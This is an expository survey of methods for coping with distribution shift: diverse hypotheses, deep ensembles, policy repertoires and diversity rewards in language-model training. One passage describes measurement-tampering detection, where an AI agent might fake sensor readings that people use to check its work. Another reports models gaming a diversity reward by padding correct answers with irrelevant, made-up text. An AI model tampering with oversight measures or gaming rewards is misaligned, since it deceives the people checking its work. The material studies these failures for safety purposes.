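The best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train a simple fully connected network and ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, on the same training set. With one set of unlabelled images, the simple network scored 89.2% and ResNet18 scored 56.7%. With another set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. So a developer who tunes the method for one shift can't assume it is well tuned for another.

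**More hypotheses did not help.** With the second-best model on the hardest bird images, D-BAT scored 57.1% whether it trained two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%, and its performance dropped when the number of hypotheses rose as high as 64. These results seriously weaken the hope that a larger set will eventually include the right rule.

Training hypotheses to disagree does not ensure that any of them will be accurate on new data. Twenty new images with two possible labels each can be labeled in more than a million ways, and a sufficiently flexible network could fit the training data while labeling them in any of those ways. Benoit and colleagues prove that 2n − 1 hypotheses can differ from one another on at least half of n new examples without any of them being right on more than half. For 20 images, that means 39 very different hypotheses, none better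 than a coin toss. The network also needs a tendency to learn the kind of rule that people have in mind, which comes from its architecture and earlier training.

The finding about numbers does not always hold. Lee and colleagues built images from four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label on its own. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. On the hardest picture, a small photograph, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely above chance. Extra heads can help when the data contain more cues than there are heads, but they may still miss the least prominent cue.

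ACE answers part of this criticism. It works over a range of mix rates if the bound is right, and developers can adjust its settings without labels from the new conditions. Its published tests don't compare different networks on the same dataset, so they don't show whether it depends less on architecture. The tests also use two heads, and adding more would complicate the method. The basic version selects examples for each way the heads can conflict, and the number of ways rises from two with two heads to 1,022 with ten.

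It is also unclear whether training models to disagree works on large datasets. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained groups of five models on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images. On slightly corrupted images, groups of independently trained models gave an average of 1.09 different answers per image, while groups trained with DivDis or D-BAT gave 1.04, so the pressure to disagree did not make the answers more varied. The test was not entirely fair to D-BAT, because the researchers trained the models simultaneously, which D-BAT's inventors had found unstable, and let only the last two layers change.

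Rubinstein and colleagues' own method trains models to disagree on training examples that are hard for them, so it does not need data from the new conditions. On two collections of images from unfamiliar categories, its five models gave more than four different answers per image on average, compared with 1.36 on ordinary test images. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy on a set of difficult photographs to 43.0%, from 37.9% for a single model. The method is therefore closer to a real hedge than DivDis, D-BAT or ACE. However, a version tuned to detect corrupted images gave five different answers even to ordinary ones, so training models to disagree can also damage their agreement on familiar cases.

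### The right hypothesis must be present and recognisable

A few labelled examples can identify the best hypothesis in a set, but they cannot add a missing one. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) give a reward model up to 100 heads, each representing one hypothesis, and use one to five labelled examples to weight them. Each head's weight is proportional to e^(−L), where L is its total error on those examples, so a head with no mistakes gets about 20 times the weight of a head with three. Across 32 tasks involving different users' preferences, this weighting raised accuracy by 20%.

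In the same work, reweighting helped less than retraining when the set did not cover the target well. On a test of recognising the less harmful of two answers, reweighting raised the model's accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model retrained on examples of harmlessness reached 73.3%. Reweighting is fast and needs little data, but it can only combine what the heads have already learned.

Without labels, it is hard to tell which hypothesis is right, because a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that adapt to new conditions by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs that differed only in their random seed were almost equally confident after adapting, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Keeping several adapted versions,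 encouraging them to differ and averaging their answers improved on existing methods by 1 to 4 percentage points. This approach makes the result more stable but doesn't show which version is right.

Sometimes people know enough about a problem's structure to choose between hypotheses without labelling any new cases. Daniels and colleagues tried this on measurement tampering detection, a test for situations where an AI agent might interfere with the sensors people use to check its work. In one of the two datasets, the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault. The detector learns from trusted cases, where the sensors are accurate, and must then separate real successes from faked ones in untrusted cases. Both "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report it is safe" fit the trusted cases perfectly.

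The agent in these tests never tampers when the outcome is good. If the two hypotheses conflict, the sensors must therefore be showing a success that did not happen, and the right hypothesis is the one that classifies the outcome as bad. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on the diamond dataset. On the other dataset, which used generated stories, it clearly beat DivDis and simpler detectors but did not beat the best method.

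The best method learns from cases where an agent tampered with some sensors but not others, so that their readings conflict. ACE did not use the untrusted readings, so it might still work if they never conflict. The tests used small language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes, which matched ACE's bound of 0.1. In a real deployment, nobody would know that rate in advance. The rule that identifies the right hypothesis would also fail if an agent sometimes tampered after good outcomes.

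## Averaging the predictions of separately trained models

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same kind of network several times on the same data and average the predictions. Unlike most methods that train hypotheses to disagree, a deep ensemble doesn't need examples from the new conditions or someone to pick the right hypothesis afterward.

### How averaging reduces error

Each of the k networks in a deep ensemble starts from different random weights and usually sees the training examples in a different order, so each ends up with different weights. Given an input x, network i assigns a probability p_i(y | x) to every possible answer y, and the ensemble uses the plain average:

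p(y | x) = (1/k) Σ p_i(y | x)

The gain is easiest to see when the models predict a number. Let y be the true value, f_i the prediction of member i, and f̄ the average prediction. Each member's error splits into two parts, (f_i − f̄) and (f̄ − y). Squaring their sum and averaging over the members removes the cross term, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

(f̄ − y)² = (1/k) Σ (f_i − y)² − (1/k) Σ (f_i − f̄)²

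The ensemble's squared error equals the average member's squared error minus the members' diversity.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The average prediction is 10.5, and each member is 2.5 away from it, so the diversity is 6.25 and the ensemble's error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. Now suppose the members predict 8 and 7. Their squared errors are still 4 and 9, but both predictions are too low. The average prediction is 7.5, the diversity is 0.25, and the ensemble's error is 6.5 − 0.25 = 6.25.

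The same identity holds for the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities. It guarantees only that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member, not its best one. If the true value is 10 and two members predict 10 and 13, their average has a squared error of 2.25, while the first member's error is 0. The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy, which depends only on whether the top answer is right. If every member relies on the same shortcut, their predictions will differ little when it fails, and the ensemble's error will be close to the average member's. The networks that Shah's team combined, for example, all relied on the simplest feature.

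### Accuracy, calibration and detection

Deep ensembles can bring three benefits under distribution shift, which people often confuse:

- **Accuracy** is the share of inputs that the system gets right.
- **Calibration** is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.
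- **Detection** is the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of objects outside the known categories. The usual score is the chance that a random unfamiliar input looks more uncertain to the system than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

If one model assigns a 95% probability that a blurred photograph shows a cat and another assigns 95% to a dog, their average gives the two animals equal probability. The ensemble still can't identify the animal, but it avoids assigning high probability to a wrong answer, as at least one of the models does.

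*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) measured all three benefits using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It tested the networks on ordinary images, on images with the most severe grade of artificial corruption, such as blur or noise, and on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories.

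| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 32.3% | 0.893 |
| MC Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 25.1% | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 30.8% | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.924 |

MC Dropout runs one network several times, switching off random parts of it each time, and averages the results. It was as accurate on corrupted images as the deep ensemble, which beat the single network by only 1.7 percentage points. The deep ensemble's clearest advantage was in calibration, but it remained badly overconfident. It was right 57.5% of the time, and if its confidence was too high at every level, its average confidence was about 78%. The single network was right 55.8% of the time, and its average confidence would be about 88% under the same assumption.

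### Why BatchEnsemble behaves almost like one model

A deep ensemble with four members costs about four times as much to train, store and run as one network. BatchEnsemble is a cheaper design in which the members share most of their weights. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. BatchEnsemble keeps one W for all members and gives member i two short lists of numbers, r_i and s_i, which it also learns in training:

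W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Each member scales each of the layer's inputs and outputs, but all members share the weights that connect them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1.008 million.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network because its members hardly differed. Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. In the deep ensemble, it rose from 0.037 on ordinary images to 0.176 on corrupted images and 0.277 on house numbers. In BatchEnsemble, it rose from 0.002 to only 0.008 and 0.010 on the same sets. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, four BatchEnsemble members also agreed almost always, even on unfamiliar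 images, and their weights were nearly identical.

The researchers also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations available to separate networks. This limit alone doesn't explain the result, because a vanishingly small part of a space can still contain points that are far apart, as a line in a plane does. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) gives a more direct reason, which is that nothing makes members become different when they share a network and learn the same task from the same data. Separate networks also learn the same task, but all their weights start from different random values.

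The original BatchEnsemble experiments, which used larger networks and much longer training, had better results. Zamyatin's team attributes much of that improvement to network size, and the original experiments didn't measure how much the members disagreed. The new experiments used small networks and short training, so they don't show how much the members would differ at larger scale.

### Results on ImageNet

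Tests on a larger network gave similar results. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles of a widely used vision transformer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and on images corrupted at five levels of severity.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
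| Single network | 80.7% | 53.5% | 32.0% |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.5% | 53.1% | 31.7% |
| Packed Ensembles | 79.2% | 50.2% | 28.8% |
| Hydra Ensembles | 81.2% | 56.5% | 36.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 57.1% | 36.0% |

The deep ensemble beat the single network by 1.5 points on ordinary images and by 3.7 points on corrupted ones. Packed Ensembles, which divides one network into separate narrower ones, did worse than the single network. Among the methods that need little extra compute, Gabetni and colleagues' own, Hydra Ensembles, did best. It takes copies of one pretrained network, removes some of the attention heads from each, trains the copies further and merges them. The merged network took about 7% longer to run than a single network, while the three-member deep ensemble took almost three times as long.

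Şuteu and Şerban measured calibration for the same type of network, using ensembles of four networks that all came from one pretrained model. On ImageNet, the single network's calibration error rose from 4.2% under the mildest corruption to 9.6% under the most severe, while the deep ensemble's stayed below 2%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the single network's error rose from 8.2% to 23.6% and the ensemble's from 5.4% to 17.1%. Averaging reduced overconfidence in both tests, but much of it remained on CIFAR-100.

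These tests also show that accuracy, calibration and detection do not always improve together. LoRA-Ensemble adds small trainable parts to a shared, otherwise fixed network. On the most corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it was less accurate than a single network, at 59.4% against 61.3%, but its calibration error was only 3.4%. When Şuteu and Şerban raised the number of members in Packed Ensembles from 4 to 16 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.9% and calibration error rose from 1.9% to 11.9%. Detection was no worse, at 0.842 with 16 members compared with 0.823 with 4.

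Şuteu and Şerban's own method had the opposite problem. Its members share a network's main weights but differ in how strongly they use each feature. On ordinary ImageNet images, this reduced the calibration error from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the score for detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones fell from 0.790 to 0.780. Their explanation is that a blurred image of a dog still activates the features a network has learned for dogs, so members that weight those features differently can disagree usefully about it. An unfamiliar object may activate no informative features, in which case reweighting doesn't help. LoRA-Ensemble's members also share most of their network, but it had the best detection score in that test, 0.809. The researchers think this is because its added parts change the shared network more.

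### Making variants of one finished network

Perturb-and-Correct, the method by Quint that disturbs one layer of a network and repairs the next, is designed mainly for detection. For each variant, it makes random changes to the weights of one layer, so that the values the layer passes on change from h(x) to h̃(x). It then finds new weights W̃ and offsets b̃ for the next layer that minimise

Σ ‖W̃h̃(x) + b̃ − (Wh(x) + b)‖²

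over a set of familiar examples, with a penalty for moving far from the original W and b. This requires no labels, because the target is the original network's own internal values. On inputs similar to those examples, the repair cancels most of the disturbance. On other inputs it may not, and the variants then disagree.

On CIFAR-10, the variants together were 95.6% accurate, compared with 95.7% for the original network and 96.6% for a deep ensemble of five networks. The variants were slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, scoring 0.916 against 0.911 on those most like the familiar ones. They mainly save training time. The original network took 8,010 seconds to train and making the variants took at most about 100 seconds more, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Running 50 variants takes about as long as running 50 separate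 networks.

The variants helped less on ImageNet, where accuracy fell slightly, from 81.1% to 80.8%. Calibration error on familiar images fell from 9.1% to 5.4%, but Quint also rescaled the ensemble's confidence using familiar images, so the variants may not account for all of that improvement. Detection of the harder unfamiliar images rose from 0.735, using the original network's confidence, to 0.765. But a detector that measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of familiar images scored 0.788 with one network.

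Disagreement among the models also does not always rise under shift. In one set of experiments, networks predicted the movements of simulated robots, and the shifted data came from robots acting at random. Detection of the shifted data was almost perfect for three of the robots but scored 0.343 for a humanoid one, which is worse than guessing.

Perturb-and-Correct therefore mainly adds a warning signal rather than new abilities. Its variants are all built from one network's features, so if that network had learned to rely on the digit and ignore the vehicle, the variants probably would too.

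### Would one larger model do as well?

An ensemble has several times as many weights as one of its members, so a single member-sized network is a weak baseline. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued that a larger single network can be as robust as an ensemble and estimate uncertainty equally well. They compared ensembles against more than 200 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

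Earlier research found that a network's accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles follow the same relationship. An ensemble does better than its members under shift because it is more accurate in general, so a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images should do about as well.

They measured uncertainty as U = 1 − Σp², where p is the probability a model gives a class and the sum covers all classes. U is 0 when a model is certain. An ensemble's U equals the average U of its members plus the variance between their predictions. Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%, and another does the reverse. Each has a U of 0.18, but their average prediction, an even split, has a U of 0.5. The remaining 0.32 comes from their disagreement.

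The ensemble's models disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when Abe's team compared images on which the individual models were equally unsure, the models disagreed almost equally on both kinds. Disagreement therefore added little evidence of a shift beyond the models' individual uncertainty. The shifted images still belonged to familiar categories, so this result is weaker evidence about detecting unfamiliar objects.

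Much of the later work cannot settle the argument because it compares an ensemble with a single network no larger than one of the ensemble's members. The deep ensemble's growing lead on corrupted ImageNet images is consistent with Abe's account, since a larger single network that scored 82.2% on ordinary images might also have scored about 57% on corrupted ones. Zamyatin's explanation of the earlier BatchEnsemble results also favours the larger network.

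Some experiments by Yunis favour the ensemble. Yunis trained ten ResNet-18 networks and one network four times as wide on small ImageNet images, then froze them and trained a linear classifier on their features to recognise the CIFAR-100 categories. The classifier reached 29.8% accuracy with features from the ten small networks and 25.1% with features from the wide one, although the wide network had 181 million weights and the small ones had about 110 million in total. But the ten networks supply more features, which could account for some of the difference.

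This experiment uses labelled examples from the new task to measure how much useful information the networks have extracted, not how well their averaged predictions perform. Both results can be right, because a larger network may be just as good at the same task on altered images, while several small networks may learn more that helps with a different task. So far, the case for deep ensembles as a hedge is stronger where developers can retrain the final step than where the system must answer immediately.

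### Forcing the members apart

Yunis tried to increase diversity by training networks one after another and preventing each from using the most important directions in its predecessors' weights. On the images that combine a digit with a vehicle, later networks came to rely on the vehicle. On ImageNet, however, the method raised transfer accuracy only from 29.8% to 30.4%, probably because networks can represent the same features with different weights.

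A penalty on similar internal representations worked much better and raised the accuracy to 35.7%. It compares which images two networks treat as alike, so rearranging a network's weights doesn't reduce the penalty. The gain did not extend to language modelling. Yunis trained small models on children's stories and tested them on an encyclopedia in simple English, and none of four ways of encouraging diversity clearly beat independent training.

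*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, a 2024 follow-up by Abe's team, found that forcing the predictions themselves apart makes high-capacity models perform worse, according to Şuteu and Şerban. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the true value of a quantity is 10, the errors in predictions of 8 and 13 partly cancel when averaged. But a strong classifier already gives the right answer a probability near 1 on most inputs. If one member's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.70, no other member can make up for it by rising to 1.28. Disagreement on easy cases therefore means that at least one member has become worse.

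Şuteu and Şerban's method has a setting for how strongly the ensemble members specialise in different features. On CIFAR-100, an intermediate level gave the best combination of accuracy and calibration. Later work supports Abe's warning about forcing predictions to differ, but Yunis's image results show that encouraging different features can still help.

### When the members fail together

Averaging gives every member the same influence, even if most of them are poor at the cases that become common after a shift. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, say that ensembles frequently fail outside their training distribution because members can fail together, so their errors do not cancel. Choosing the members' weights by their accuracy on familiar data doesn't prevent this. Their remedy chooses weights that make the ensemble less fragile. They define fragility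 as the smallest κ for which

R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ D(q ‖ q₀)

holds for every possible mix of labels q. R is the ensemble's average Brier score with weights w, τ is the error that developers will accept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the familiar mix q₀. A small κ means that error grows slowly as the mix changes. The algorithm finds a damaging mix by giving extra weight to the labels with the highest errors, adjusts the members' weights to do better on it, and repeats.

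The researchers combined eight language models to sort questions into six types and to rate film reviews on a five-point scale. They then changed the mix of labels until every test case came from the class on which the models did worst on average.

| How the ensemble weighted its members | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 61.7% | 25.1% |
| For lowest average error on familiar data | 67.1% | 28.3% |
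| For the worst-off group | 69.9% | 32.5% |
| For lowest fragility | 72.0% | 36.3% |

The equally weighted ensemble rated reviews only slightly more accurately than the 20% expected from guessing among five ratings. The test was deliberately harsh, because it used the class that the models found hardest as a group, which makes shared failure likely. Averaged over all degrees of shift, the least fragile ensemble scored 74.1% on questions, against 71.3% for the best single model. An ensemble with weights chosen for familiar data did no better than that single model. On film reviews, the least fragile ensemble beat the best single model by 0.4 points.

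Cetinkaya and colleagues' method can give more influence to a model that handles the hard class well, but it can't supply an ability that all eight models lack. Its guarantee covers changes in how common each label is, but not changes in what the inputs look like. The method makes the same trade as bet-hedging. On film reviews, accepting a larger error τ on familiar data generally improved accuracy under the severe shift but lowered it when there was no shift.

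## Keeping a repertoire of behaviours for the same task

An ensemble of classifiers can average its predictions, but averaging actions can be disastrous. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their actions sends the agent straight into it. An agent with a repertoire instead uses one policy at a time and tries others when the usual one stops working.

### Rewarding policies for being different

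Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained such agents with a method called SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning). The agent practises in a single environment, and one network represents all its policies. At the start of each attempt the network receives a random number z, which selects the policy for the whole attempt. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and estimates which policy is running. The reward at each step is

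r_task + α × 1[R ≥ R* − ε] × (ln q(z | s) − ln p(z))

Here r_task is the ordinary reward, q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right policy after seeing state s, p(z) is that policy's share of all attempts, and α is a weight. With five equally common policies, the last bracket is 0 if q is 1/5, the same as chance, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if q is 1. A policy therefore gets more reward for visiting states that the others don't. The term 1[R ≥ R* − ε] applies this bonus only when the attempt's total reward R is within ε of R*, the best total that an ordinary agent achieved.

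In a changed environment, the agent runs each of its five policies once and keeps the one with the highest reward. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots by adding an obstacle, pushing on a joint or switching off motors. SMERL was at least as robust as standard agents with one policy or five. Five standard policies usually beat one, so part of the gain came from having several to try. Under the largest changes, every method failed on most tasks.

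Results for one of the robots, a running "cheetah", show how much the gain depends on testing the policies. Scores closer to zero are better, and the third column gives the expected score for an agent that picks one of its five policies at random.

| Force on the joint | Policy that was best in training | Average of the five | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −91 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −92 | −84 |
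| 300 | −424 | −528 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −709 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −1,088 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,292 | −1,238 |

At every level of force, choosing a policy at random did worse than keeping the usual one. At a force of 500, choosing the best policy after a trial more than halved the loss, and that policy had been the worst in training.

If the repertoire covers every policy within ε of the best in training, it is also guaranteed to contain the best policy for any new environment that meets two conditions. That policy must have been within ε of the best in training, and the change must not alter what happens when the agent follows it. A blocked path meets both conditions if another path is nearly as short, but an injury that disrupts every gait the robot has practised does not. Raising ε covers more changes but also lets in worse policies.

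### Storing the best policy of each kind

Developers using SMERL must set the number of policies in advance, and it is usually small. Quality-diversity search can store thousands of policies. Developers choose a few measurable features of behaviour, divide their possible values into cells, and keep the best policy found for each cell. For example, a hopping gait competes only with similar gaits, so a faster running gait can't replace it.

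The classic demonstration is by Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. They described the gaits of a six-legged robot by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. With five levels per leg, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A search that simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot filled about 13,000 of them. The researchers then damaged the real robot, which looked for a new gait as follows:

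1. It starts with the simulated speed of every gait as a prediction, but gives these predictions low confidence.
2. It picks a gait that it predicts will be fast or whose speed is very uncertain, walks with it and measures the speed with a camera.
3. It updates the prediction for that gait and for similar ones. One failure can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits that rely on the broken leg.
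4. It stops when a gait it has tried is faster than 90% of the best speed it predicts for any gait.

If the best prediction is 0.30 metres per second, the search ends when a gait exceeds 0.27. Failed trials lower the predictions, so this threshold can fall. The table compares the median speed after adaptation with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
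|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to adapt, with no information about which part was broken. The damage was a real distribution shift, since every stored gait came from simulations of an intact robot. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because it could not adapt. A standard search over the gait's 36 underlying settings, without the stored gaits, found nothing that worked, which is better evidence for the repertoire.

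*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that builds its repertoire through practice in the real world, without a simulator. It beat the comparison methods in only five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones.

### Finding the features automatically

Choosing good features takes knowledge of the task, and a poor choice can exclude useful behaviour. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives features from the states each policy visits and the actions it takes there. It turns this record into a list of 100 numbers, with similar lists for policies that behave alike. It then compresses the lists to four features that capture most of the variation, giving more weight to better policies. It recalculates these features several times as the search finds new behaviour.

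They tested the resulting collections on a simulated two-legged walker after changing the ground's friction or the robot's mass. Each score below is the total reward of a collection's best policy over the range of changes.

| Method | Changed friction | Changed mass |
|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 1,430 | 296 |
| Aurora, which learns features from the states visited | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora, which learns them from whole sequences of states | 1,226 | 272 |
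| DvD-ES, which trains a small, diverse group of policies | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 496 | 71 |
| Quality-diversity search with hand-picked features | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD beat its closest rival by about 9% in each test. The search using hand-picked features did badly because it never found a good walker even under normal conditions, so its scores are weak evidence about adaptation. The comparison also doesn't count the trials needed to find the best policy in each collection. This favours large collections over SMERL and DvD-ES, which had only ten policies each.

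Hedayatian and Nikolaidis expect only some of the policies to cope with a change. Many of AutoQD's policies failed when friction or mass changed, while a few did exceptionally well. Even in the normal environment, AutoQD's policies averaged a reward of −33, although the best scored 239. DvD-ES's policies averaged 182, and the best scored 196. A developer who can test the policies after a shift should therefore prefer AutoQD's collection, but one who has to pick a policy without testing would be much better off with DvD-ES.

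Searching for variety can also reduce performance. SMERL's best policy outperformed AutoQD's best in four of six tasks under normal conditions. AutoQD found many policies that made a simulated cheetah slide slowly along the ground with slightly different joint movements. These policies counted as diverse, but most would be poor substitutes for running.

### What a trial costs

Choosing a policy by trial requires a way to measure success and survive failure. The six-legged robot had both, since its camera measured its speed and a bad gait meant only a few seconds of slow walking. A car that starts to skid can't try eight ways of braking. Only one policy in a repertoire has to work, but if a failure is irreversible, the search for that policy can itself cause disaster. If each trial had a 5% chance of destroying the robot, eight trials would have a 34% chance of destroying it.

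Trials in simulation are safe, but simulating the new conditions accurately requires knowing what has changed. The damaged robot used trial and error because it lacked that information. Its stored predictions reduced the number of trials from a possible 13,000 to about eight. However, it selected gaits for their predicted speed and the information they would provide, not for their safety. Where failures could be serious, an agent would also need to predict which trials could do harm.

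For classifiers, a trial means checking predictions against labelled examples. Pace, Russo and Shanahan (2020), in *Learning Diverse Representations for Fast Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, borrowed the idea of quality-diversity search to train networks that rely on different features. In their main test, a handwritten digit's colour predicted its label with up to 85% accuracy, and its shape with up to 75%. When they made colour useless, a standard network's accuracy fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing, but the better of two diverse networks reached 69.8%. The method had kept a rule that fitted the training data less well than colour did. However, it used 1,000 labelled images from the new conditions for selection and tuning, and with five networks the best one reached only 61.8%.

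### How reinforcement learning narrows language models

Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so repeated attempts at one question can produce different solutions. Researchers measure this breadth with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two right answers out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

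Accuracy on single attempts can hide a loss of breadth. Suppose one model solves each problem on half of its attempts, while another always solves half of the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9% for the first and still 50% for the second. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can push a model towards the second pattern, because it raises the probability of solutions that have already succeeded and leaves less for others.

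Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, measured this on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and tested a remedy.

| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard method | 73.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the remedy | 74.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before reinforcement learning | 48.1% | 84.8% |
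| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, standard method | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the remedy | 54.1% | 81.5% |

The standard method made both models better on the first attempt but worse over 32 attempts. The remedy more than reversed the loss for Qwen but recovered less than half of it for Llama. Standard training does not always cause narrowing, since it raised this Qwen model's pass@32 from 26.7% to 33.7% on AIME 2025, a harder competition with 30 problems.

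The remedy changes how training treats mistakes. The standard method has the model attempt each problem several times and penalises all wrong answers to it equally. Xu and colleagues found that some wrong answers nevertheless become more likely during training and take probability away from other approaches. They multiply the penalty for a wrong answer by

1 + α ln(1 + eᶜ)

where c is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. In the experiments, they divided c by the answer's length and set α to 1. The factor is then 1.7 for an answer whose probability has not changed, 3.1 if c is 2 and only 1.05 if c is −3. This discourages errors in which the model has become more confident, without rewarding variety for its own sake.

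### When models game a reward for variety

Other methods reward variety directly. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, asked models to recommend a city to visit. After training on quality alone, a model chose Tokyo in 97 of 100 answers and New York in the other three. Their alternative generates a group of answers to each prompt and maximises

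Σ r(x, y_i) + α ln det(L)

The first term adds up the quality scores of answers y_i to prompt x. L is a table of how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, and its determinant, det(L), measures how much the group varies. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they are unrelated. In a larger group, any exact duplicate makes the determinant zero. In practice the researchers add 1 to each diagonal entry of L so that duplicates don't make the determinant's logarithm infinitely negative.

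This measure produced 11 different cities in 100 answers. Rewarding the average distance between pairs of answers worked less well, because two distant clusters are enough for a high average. It produced New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the determinant method raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2% and left pass@1 almost unchanged, at 76.3% compared with 76.8%.

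The mathematics results depended on a reward model that scored the entire response. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look diverse. In one response, it correctly worked out how many coins someone had, then added an unrelated question about powers of five. When the researchers tried counting diversity only to the extent that a response resembled its prompt, the model followed a correct answer about Bobby's lunch breaks with a made-up problem about Bobby's dog.

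Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, saw a similar failure when they rewarded diversity in all answers. Responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. Penalizing length stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. Their method, DIVER, gives the bonus only to correct answers, much as SMERL gives it only to policies that do the task well. This condition alone can't rule out padding, since the padded answers in Chen's experiments were correct. DIVER also caps the bonus and gradually reduces its weight during training.

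On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, DIVER reached a pass@32 of 50.0%, 6.7 percentage points (two problems) above a rival method designed to keep the model's choices varied.

### Shifted conditions or more attempts at similar problems

Most of these language-model results come from giving models extra attempts at the kind of problem they trained on. Xu's models were trained and tested on mathematics, and Chen's were trained and tested on the same four kinds of task. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. That makes sense when a program can check each attempt, as with a formal proof, but less so for medical advice, where a patient needs one answer and has no answer key to check it against.

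*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) tests distribution shift more directly, though with small agents in simple grid worlds. The method scores each set of four attempts by multiplying the average reward by the set's diversity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Four identical successes score 0 if their diversity is 0, while three successes and a failure with a diversity of 0.6 score 0.45. Every attempt in a set receives the same learning signal, so training can reinforce an unusual attempt that failed, whereas SMERL and DIVER withhold their bonus in such cases. The agents succeeded more often over several attempts and coped better with large changes to their starting situation.

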